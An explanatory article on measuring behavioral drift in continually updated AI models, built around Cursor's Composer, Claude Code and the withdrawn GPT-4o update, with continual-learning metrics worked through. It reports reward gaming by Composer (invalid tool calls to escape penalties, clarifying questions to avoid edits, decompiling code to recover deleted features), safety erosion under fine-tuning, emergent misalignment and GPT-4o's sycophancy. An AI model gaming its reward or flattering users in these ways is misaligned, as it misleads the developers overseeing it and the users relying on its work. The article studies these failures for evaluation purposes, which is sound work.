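# Measuring behavioral drift in continually updated AI models

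## What can change when a deployed model is updated

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets during training. After releasing a model, developers often train the weights further, rewrite the instructions that precede every conversation, alter server settings and let assistants keep notes about users, often without changing the product's name. Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a model tends to act, such as how readily it flatters users, refuses requests, asks questions or accepts correction. Measuring drift means determining whether such a tendency has changed, and by how much, when the test questions, users and graders may have changed too.

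Composer, a programming model made by Cursor, changes unusually often. It works as an agent that takes a request in plain English, then reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor's main product is an AI code editor. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November.

### A new snapshot every five hours

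*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

Cursor's editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards, which its training system uses to calculate how to adjust all the weights. The team then checks the adjusted model for significant regressions on its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, the new version goes live and its sessions supply the data for the next round. Each round takes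 about five hours. The rounds are short because this training method assumes that the data came from the model being adjusted, so every adjustment makes the existing data slightly out of date.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, the feature that proposes a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so the model does better to make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same volume of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01),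 so anyone tracking only that number would have seen almost no sign that the model was making fewer suggestions.

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. The researchers give no sample sizes or margins of error and do not say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points, so it is hard to know how much to trust the two smaller numbers.

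Composer also picked up unwanted habits. An agent acts through tool calls, which are formatted commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor's pipeline at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other habit, which was harder to see, was putting off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it never wrote. Cursor has not published this reward function, but Tab's reward arithmetic shows how the habit could develop. When an edit has a negative expected reward, asking a question with zero reward scores better. Tab was designed to hold back in such cases, but nothing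 in Composer's reward discouraged the growing number of questions, and its editing rate fell steeply. The team noticed because it was monitoring that rate, and it changed the reward function to stabilize it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of gaming is harder to get away with among live users than in a simulated test, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for clarifying questions, which are polite and often welcome, and by their own account it was monitoring that exposed the problem. Also, if the A/B figure for persistent edits counts only the edits that Composer made, a model that avoids risky edits will raise the figure.

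Later versions brought more such cases. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a model that began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or used only the terminal, and the team added rewards to counter these habits. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working codebases and asked the model to rebuild them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, monitoring tools found that the model had once reverse-engineered the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function signature, and in another task had decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface.

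### Snapshot, disposition, capability, drift

A snapshot is a model's weights as they stood on a given date. A continually updated model is one whose weights, prompt, settings or memory keep changing after release, often under the same name. Composer is an example, because each round of Cursor's loop replaces one snapshot with another.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way when one could act otherwise. Some papers call this a propensity. For example, a shop assistant who tells every customer that the jacket fits has a disposition to flatter.

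A capability is what someone or something can do when trying. A person who is fluent in French still has that capability on a day when she speaks only English.

Drift is a change in a disposition between two points in time, whether or not anyone intended it. A teacher who gives higher marks each year for essays of the same quality has drifted, even if she never decided to. Composer's shift from editing to asking was also drift, though it also involved capability, since the model put off the edits it was most likely to get wrong.

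### What changes under one name

New weights are the most obvious kind of update. In a loop like Cursor's, several sets of weights may soon be in use at once, because Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. A product's behavior also depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's first message), on serving and reasoning settings, such as how long the model may think before it answers, and on memory. If an assistant stores a user's request for blunt criticism, it may be blunter with her a month later, even with the same weights and system prompt.

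An AI product's behavior can change even when the model's weights do not, as happened with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026. Users complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that neither the weights nor the API, the interface through which outside programs reach the model, was involved. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the user interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the clearing recur at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to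 the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. LeadDev reports that this measurably reduced coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule. Anthropic writes in its postmortem that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, that the first reports were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, and that its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. An automated test that runs without an hour's pause, for example, will never trigger the 26 March bug.

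### One formula, four moving parts

Nearly every measurement of a model's behavior has the same form. Someone puts inputs to the model, collects the replies, grades them and takes the average:

$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_{\,x \sim D_t,\;\; y \sim m_t(\cdot \mid x,\, c_t)}\big[\,J_t(x, y)\,\big]$$

$S_t$ is the measured score at time $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs $x$ drawn from $D_t$ and replies $y$ drawn from the model $m_t$ in context $c_t$. $J_t(x, y)$ is the grade the judge gives to reply $y$. To measure flattery, for instance, a tester might collect 500 messages asking for an opinion on a flawed business plan, let the model answer each one, and have the judge give 1 to a reply that praises the flaw and 0 to any other. If 150 replies get a 1, the estimated score is 0.30.

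Every symbol with a subscript $t$ can change between two dates.

| Symbol | What it stands for | A change that would move the score |
|---|---|---|
| $m_t$ | the model snapshot | Cursor deploys a new Composer |
| $c_t$ | the context: system prompt, tools, serving and reasoning settings, memory | Anthropic caps the text between tool calls |
| $D_t$ | the evaluation distribution: the mix of test questions or user conversations | users start to bring harder problems |
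| $J_t$ | the judge, often another language model | a tester replaces the grading model with a newer one |

CursorBench is a real example of a moving $D_t$. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that the tasks are regularly refreshed to match what developers now ask for, and that the median task in the third edition is more than twice the size of the median task in the first. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on that third edition. Cursor later reported a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1 for Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division on a larger base. Because the two models were tested on different editions, the drop of almost thirteen points is not evidence that the later model is worse at programming.

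Changes can also cancel. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations are requests for facts and half are requests for feedback on the user's own work. The old snapshot flatters in 10% of the factual conversations and 50% of the feedback ones, so the overall score is 30%. The new snapshot flatters in 20% and 60%, ten points more in each group. Over the same months, however, factual requests have grown to three quarters of all conversations. The new score is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, which is again 30%. Scoring the new snapshot on the old mix brings the drift to light:

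$$S(m_1, D_1) - S(m_0, D_0) = \underbrace{S(m_1, D_0) - S(m_0, D_0)}_{40\% \,-\, 30\%} + \underbrace{S(m_1, D_1) - S(m_1, D_0)}_{30\% \,-\, 40\%}$$

Replacing the judge can also hide a real change in the model. Suppose the old judge catches 60% of flattering replies, the new one catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If the true rate of flattery falls from 30% to 20%, the measured rate stays at 18% despite the improvement.

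An evaluation involves four parts (the model snapshot, system prompt, test questions and judge), and since each can be old or new, there are sixteen possible combinations. A developer who reruns its evaluation after an update sees only two of them, all old and all new. Attributing a change in results to one part requires varying that part while holding the other three fixed, which is possible only if someone has kept the old version of all four. Even then, the attribution can depend on the order of the swaps, for example if a new system prompt affects the new weights more than the old ones. People who can reach a model only through a company's servers can seldom hold anything fixed except their own questions and judge, and the company may not announce changes to the model or system prompt.

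For each evaluation job, Cursor runs a pinned version (a frozen copy) of the production servers and the editor, so that the model is tested in the environment users have. This keeps $c_t$ steady within a job and faithful to the product. It does not by itself make a March score comparable with a June score, since the production system may have changed in between. A comparable June score requires running the March copy again.

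### Drift from what?

Much drift is deliberate. For Composer 2.5, Cursor set out to change the model's communication style and how much effort it spends on a task, which Cursor believes existing benchmarks do not capture well. One of its techniques inserts a short hint at the point in a session where the model went wrong. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, the hint can list the available tools. Cursor then trains the model, without the hint, toward the reply it would have given with the hint.

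Composer 2 had already had a penalty for effort in its reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$ (values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy), the penalty is $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$. Going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, and so does going from 99 to 120 units. Each extra unit of work is therefore penalized more on a quick request than on a long one, because the team wanted quick answers to easy requests and longer thought on hard ones. If a tester found that Composer now thinks less about easy questions, the drift would be real but intended.

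So a measurement needs a stated reference. One option is an earlier snapshot, for example to test whether the model flatters users more than it did in March. This comparison is concrete, but any faults in that snapshot become part of the baseline, and a developer that compares each update only with the one before can miss a gradual change. At one update every five hours, there are about 144 in a month. If each lowers the editing rate by a tenth of a point, no single comparison is likely to show it, but the rate falls by more than fourteen points over the month. Comparing every update with the same snapshot all month would reveal the decline.

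The other candidate is a written specification of the desired behavior. One might prefer it because users may reward a model for flattering them, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A specification can also describe different behavior for different situations. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing, but not to get out of work by asking. A single editing rate cannot capture this, because the rate should be low on some prompts and high on others. The Composer 2 team has separate evaluations that come closer. They test how the model handles ambiguous prompts, questions that need an answer but no edit, and user feedback that interrupts a task. To detect the habit of asking clarifying questions to get out of work, a tester would also need clear requests for which Composer should make the edit without asking.

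## Continual-learning metrics and what they leave out

Continual learning, the study of training a model on one task after another, has standard metrics for what the model gains and loses along the way. The field developed around catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task often gets much worse at earlier ones because the new training overwrites weights they depended on. These metrics seem applicable to a model like Composer, which has a new snapshot every few hours, and they measure lost skills well. However, they cover only the tasks that somebody chose to train and treat a higher score as better, so they are poorly suited to measuring tendencies such as flattery or refusal.

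### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, noted that most earlier papers reported only the average performance across all tasks. They proposed testing the model on every task after every training stage. The results form a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$. A row gives the model's accuracy on every task after one stage, and a column shows how accuracy on one task changes over training.

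In an invented example, a developer trains an assistant on questions about medicine, then contracts, then tax. Every question has four options, so an untrained model that guesses scores .25.

| | Medical | Contracts | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 (medical) | .90 | .30 | .20 |
| After stage 2 (contracts) | .80 | .88 | .35 |
| After stage 3 (tax) | .70 | .84 | .86 |

The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model trained on it. Scores below the diagonal are for tasks from earlier stages, and scores above it are for tasks the model has not trained on yet.

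Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, where $T$ is the number of tasks:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} = \frac{.70+.84+.86}{3} = .80$$

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. It compares the last row with the diagonal:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big) = \frac{(.70-.90)+(.84-.88)}{2} = -.12$$

Forward transfer is the head start that earlier training gives on a task the model has not reached. It compares the score one stage before the training with $b_j$, the score of an untrained model:

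$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\big) = \frac{(.30-.25)+(.35-.25)}{2} = .075$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used backward transfer to measure how much a plain network forgot as it learned twenty tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the network finished with an average accuracy of .53 and a backward transfer of −.08. With five passes, it finished at .43 and −.40, so training longer on each task made the network forget far more of the earlier ones.

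Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, added a forgetting measure, which compares the final score on a task with the best score the model ever had on it:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\Big) = \frac{(.90-.70)+(.88-.84)}{2} = .12$$

In this example, forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, because the model was best at each task right after training on it. Chaudhry and colleagues give a case where the two differ. Accuracy on the first task is .7, .8, .6 and .5 over four stages. Backward transfer is a loss of .2, measured from the initial .7, and forgetting is a loss of .3, measured from the peak of .8.

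A model whose weights never changed would forget nothing, so researchers also measure intransigence, the failure to learn something new. Intransigence on a task is the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the accuracy of the model that learned in stages. If the reference model scored .90 on the tax task and the model that learned in stages scored .86, intransigence for that task would be .04.

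### One name, several formulas

Papers calculate forward transfer, backward transfer and average accuracy in different ways. *FreeMOCA* (2026), which applies continual learning to malicious code analysis, calculates forward transfer by averaging all the scores above the diagonal of the results matrix, without subtracting a baseline. Its backward transfer averages the losses after every later stage, not only the last one. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), forward transfer is the score right after training on a task minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) averages accuracy over all the stages, so a good early snapshot can offset a bad final one.

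On the example, with separate models that score .85 on contracts and .88 on tax, the formulas give:

| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | .075 |
| Forward transfer | *FreeMOCA* | .283 |
| Forward transfer | *Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* | .005 |
| Backward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −.12 |
| Backward transfer | *FreeMOCA* | −.113 |
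| Average accuracy | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | .80 |
| Average accuracy | *Bayesian Structure Adaptation* | .83 |

A paper can cite another for its forgetting metric and still use a different formula, so anyone who compares forgetting across papers has to check the formulas first. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) credit their metric to Chaudhry and colleagues but measure forgetting from the accuracy just after learning, not from the best past accuracy. Their version gives .2 on the four-stage case above.

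### A column nobody trained

Suppose a tester also sends each snapshot of the example model a set of harmful requests, such as how to forge a prescription, and records the share it refuses. The model refuses 95% after the first stage, 93% after the second and 70% after the third, so it has become six times as likely to comply (30% against 5%). Average accuracy is still .80, backward transfer −.12, forgetting .12 and forward transfer .075, because all four formulas use only the three columns for medical, contract and tax questions.

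Treating refusal as a fourth task only partly solves the problem. Backward transfer needs a diagonal entry, which refusal lacks because no stage taught it. Average accuracy can include the new column, but averaging makes the drop look smaller. The four-column average would be .84 if refusals stayed at .95 and .775 if they fell to .70. A 25-point fall in refusals therefore lowers the average by about six points, and in a matrix with twenty tasks it would lower it by little more than one.

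Methods for preventing forgetting tend to have the same gap. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that they protect the tasks a model has learned but not the behavior that makes it safe to deploy. This matters because training a model on contracts, for example, often changes which requests it refuses.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, weakens a model's refusals. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples, which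 cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary datasets of everyday instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened the refusals, though less. The researchers suggest that the cause was either forgetting of the safety training or an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless.

Each dataset in their setup came with its own system prompt, and the original model's baseline harmfulness score varied with the prompt even before any fine-tuning. A fair comparison therefore tests each fine-tuned model and the original under the same prompt.

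*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on math word problems, on judging whether a review is positive, and on code, none of which is related to harmful requests.

Narrow training can also shift behavior that seems unrelated to it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and found it in other models as well.

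The 20% is a rate on questions the researchers selected, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions, so a tester who asks only a few questions could easily miss or overstate it. The size of the effect also varies with the model and the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

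Reading the training data is a weak substitute for testing the model. In their earlier conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley's group found that training on insecure code did not cause the wider misalignment when the dataset gave a harmless reason for the code, such as a class on computer security. A developer who looked only at the code could not have told which version of the dataset was dangerous.

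### Refusals across a sequence of updates

Most of these experiments fine-tune a model once, but a continually updated model goes through many rounds. Two preprints from 2026 track safety behavior from stage to stage.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. After each stage they sent the model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged whether each reply was harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful replies. They ran all six task orders on each model, two of which appear here.

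| Model and task order | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: code, summaries, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama: science, summaries, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Mistral: code, summaries, science | 52.1% | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| Mistral: science, summaries, code | 52.1% | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% |

The rate, averaged over the six orders, rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. Over the same stages, the models lost only about 2.3 points on earlier tasks, measured from their best past scores, as in Chaudhry's measure. A developer who measured only forgetting would have concluded that the updates were going well.

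The damage from a given task also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate to 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. So testing an update on a fresh copy of the original model can badly understate its effect on a model that has already been updated several times. In a smaller check on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the rate also rose, but much less, from 2.1% to 8.5% on average.

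In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, then legal, then coding data. The model's safety score, an average of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first stage, 61.5 after the second and 43.6 after the third. Two further stages, on finance and science, lowered it to 24.9. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8 over the first three stages.

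Guo and colleagues found that training order hardly mattered, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, however, found that final rates for Llama ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Chance probably does not explain that wide range, because repeating one order with three random seeds moved the rates by only a few points. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, and Guo and colleagues' average of three scores may hide swings in any one of them. For now, it is safer to assume that order can matter.

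Both studies used small open models and, in the runs above, no safety examples. A company that puts refusal training into every update should see less damage. Guo and colleagues tried a simple version of this, with safety examples making up 10% of each stage's data. The score ended at 64.8 instead of 43.6, still well below where it began.

### When a higher score is not a better one

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wrote that larger values of their metrics are better, which holds for digit recognition because each digit has a correct label. A higher refusal rate is not always better, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests but is useless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore also measured how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

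They used both measures to compare ways of protecting refusals with replay, which mixes a few extra examples into each stage's training data. Supervised replay trains the model on prepared answers that refuse the harmful examples and help with the harmless ones. Distillation instead trains the model to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples. The figures below are for Mistral after three stages, averaged over three task orders.

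| Training | Harmful replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The four trained versions scored between 53.2 and 54.1 on the coding task, so they look nearly identical in the task columns, but they behave very differently. Someone who measured only harmful replies would choose supervised replay and release a model that refuses two thirds of harmless but alarming-sounding requests.

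Averaging the two measures can hide a loss of safety. The original Llama avoided harmful replies to 94.2% of harmful requests but answered only 27.6% of the harmless lookalikes, for an average of 60.9%. After three stages of ordinary training, averaged over all six orders of the stages, it scored 66.5% and 87.7%, for an average of 77.1%. The combined score rose by sixteen points while harmful replies became almost six times as common. Some developers would welcome the gain in helpfulness, but they would need to see both scores to decide whether it was worth the increase in harmful replies.

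Guo and colleagues' safety score has the same weakness. Each of its three parts counts for a third, so the collapse of one part alone could lower the total by at most 33.3 points. The total fell by 47.8, so at least two parts must have got worse, but readers can't tell which ones from the total.

The table also shows why retention is a poor goal for behavior. Distillation comes closest to the continual-learning ideal of losing nothing, and it kept Mistral near its original habits, which included giving harmful replies to about half of harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal, and compared it before and after training. Distillation preserved this direction almost perfectly (a similarity of .976, where 1 means unchanged) and supervised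 replay much less well (.718), yet supervised replay gave far fewer harmful replies.

### What happens between the tests

The standard matrix has one row per stage, so it doesn't record problems that arise and recover within a stage. De Lange and colleagues tested image classifiers after every weight update. In one experiment, a network learned a hundred kinds of image, five at a time, while replaying stored examples of the earlier ones. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy it had reached on each earlier task since learning it averaged 0.5%. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply whenever a new task began, then partly recovered. The researchers call this the stability gap. In a separate experiment with rotated digits, the gap grew as successive tasks became less alike.

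To capture it, they define a minimum accuracy, the average over earlier tasks of each task's worst score since the model learned it:

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\;\min_{n > t_j} A(E_j, f_n)$$

Here $f_n$ is the model after update $n$, $E_j$ is the test for task $j$, and $t_j$ is the update at which training on task $j$ ended. The invented matrix has only three rows, and its worst later scores are .70 for medical questions and .84 for contracts, which average .77. More frequent tests could lower that figure but not raise it. De Lange and colleagues found a minimum of 3.6% when they tested every thousand updates and 0.5% when they tested after every update.

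This evidence comes from small image networks, and a developer that checks each snapshot before release may never expose users to the worst moments. But occasional tests of a live product can still miss temporary changes. At Composer's pace, a monthly test skips more than a hundred releases. In the Mistral run that began with science questions, the attack success rate rose by almost 21 points over two stages and then partly fell back, so comparing only the first and last snapshots shows a rise of less than six points.

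The matrix also keeps each column's test questions fixed, which allows comparison between rows but limits the measurement to requests someone thought of at the start. De Lange and colleagues allow for an evaluation stream that changes over time, and Cursor's refreshed benchmark is an example. If users of the example assistant begin asking about divorce, the matrix has no column for those questions, and a new column would have no earlier results for comparison.

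### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows these gaps at a company that runs many tests. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small training adjustments separately for each update, then merges them into one candidate model.

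The April update included several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. OpenAI gives no weights for the signals, so these numbers are invented. A candid reply scores .8 on the main signal and .5 on user feedback, and a flattering reply scores .6 and .9. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the candid reply has the higher total when $.8(1-w)+.5w > .6(1-w)+.9w$, which means $w$ is below one third. Suppose feedback starts with no weight and three separate changes each shift .12 of the weight to it. After any one change alone, the candid reply still scores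 higher. After all three, $w$ is .36 and training starts to favor flattery.

Before the launch OpenAI ran four kinds of test.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
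| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No separate result given |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, OpenAI's word for flattery and excessive agreement, so the matrix had no column for it. The company had discussed the risk for a while, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. It was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

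The A/B test could not fill the gap because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on the test. The testers were uneasy, but OpenAI relied on the two sets of good results.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

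OpenAI's list of remedies included sycophancy evaluations in the deployment process, an optional early test phase for volunteers, and a commitment to block launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger who commented on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testers. That is fair, but unease about tone is hard to act on. If a sycophancy score had doubled since the last version, the testers would have had concrete evidence for their concern. OpenAI's account is detailed but contains no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

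### Extending the matrix

The matrix can be used to measure behavior after a few changes. One is to add a row at the top for a fixed reference snapshot. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) adds such a row for the model before any of the study's training. It measures forward transfer from that row, which makes more sense for a language model than a baseline of random guessing. The row also gives a starting value for traits that nobody trained, which have no diagonal entry.

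Each trait also needs its own columns, usually in pairs, with one for cases where the behavior is wanted and one for cases where it is not, such as harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. A test for flattery could use business plans with a serious flaw and business plans that deserve praise. If it used only the flawed plans, a model that had started criticizing everything would appear to have improved.

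Change then has to count in both directions. Let $B_{i,k}$ be the share of probes in column $k$ on which snapshot $i$ shows the behavior, with row 0 for the reference. The drift is

$$\Delta_{i,k} = B_{i,k} - B_{0,k}$$

and it keeps its sign, since a rise and a fall may both matter. Whether the drift is bad is a separate question, which needs a target range from $l_k$ to $u_k$ that someone has written down. The distance outside that range is

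$$E_{i,k} = \max\big(0,\; l_k - B_{i,k},\; B_{i,k} - u_k\big)$$

Suppose the developer of the example assistant wants it to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests and at most 5% of harmless lookalikes.

| Snapshot | Refuses harmful | Drift | Outside target | Refuses harmless | Drift | Outside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | .96 | 0 | 0 | .08 | 0 | .03 |
| After stage 1 | .95 | −.01 | 0 | .09 | +.01 | .04 |
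| After stage 2 | .93 | −.03 | .02 | .07 | −.01 | .02 |
| After stage 3 | .70 | −.26 | .25 | .03 | −.05 | 0 |

Refusals fell in both columns by the third stage. The drop is a serious fault in one column, but in the other it corrects a fault already present in the reference snapshot. A tester should report the columns separately and include the largest drift at any stage, so that the results also show changes that later reversed.

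After each stage, Guo and colleagues send the model 200 held-out harmful requests and briefly retrain it if its refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original model's (below 91.2% for a model that began at 96%). Comparing each result with the original model catches gradual losses, but retraining would never be triggered for a model that had started to refuse everything, because the check responds only to drops in the refusal rate.

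Extra columns help only with traits that somebody thought to list, and few people would have thought to ask a coding model about enslaving humanity. As a more general warning sign, Paula and colleagues measured how far each snapshot's next-word probabilities on a fixed set of reference questions had moved from the original model's. After one stage of training on central-bank statements, three small models had almost the same average accuracy across the tasks (.52 to .54), but Gemma's probabilities had moved about six times as far as those of Qwen or Llama. Two stages later, Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the three, at .32 compared with .59 and .49. Across all their snapshots, more movement was associated with lower accuracy, strongly in one task order and weakly in the reverse order. A large movement is a reason to look closer, but it does not identify what changed.

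Guo and colleagues' check took under five minutes per stage on a model with seven billion weights, so it would fit easily into a five-hour update cycle, though a much larger model would need more hardware. The harder question is how small a change 200 probes can detect, which depends on how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

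## Telling a real change from noise

If a model refuses 96% of harmful requests, the number it refuses in a sample of 200 will vary around 192. The standard error is the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent replies, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.4 percentage points when $p$ is .96 and $n$ is 200. The standard error of the difference between two such snapshots is about 2.0 points. The check by Guo and colleagues starts retraining after a measured drop of 4.8 points, which chance alone would seldom produce. But a true fall of 4.8 points would trigger retraining only about half the time, because the measured fall is as likely to be smaller as larger. A true fall of 3 points would be missed more than four times in five.

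The formula assumes that replies are independent and that they vary only because of chance on each request. Neither assumption is quite true of language models, so testers have to measure the noise as well as calculate it.

### How much an unchanged model varies

Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, its output often varies between runs of the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The output varied because servers process several requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 completions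 were identical.

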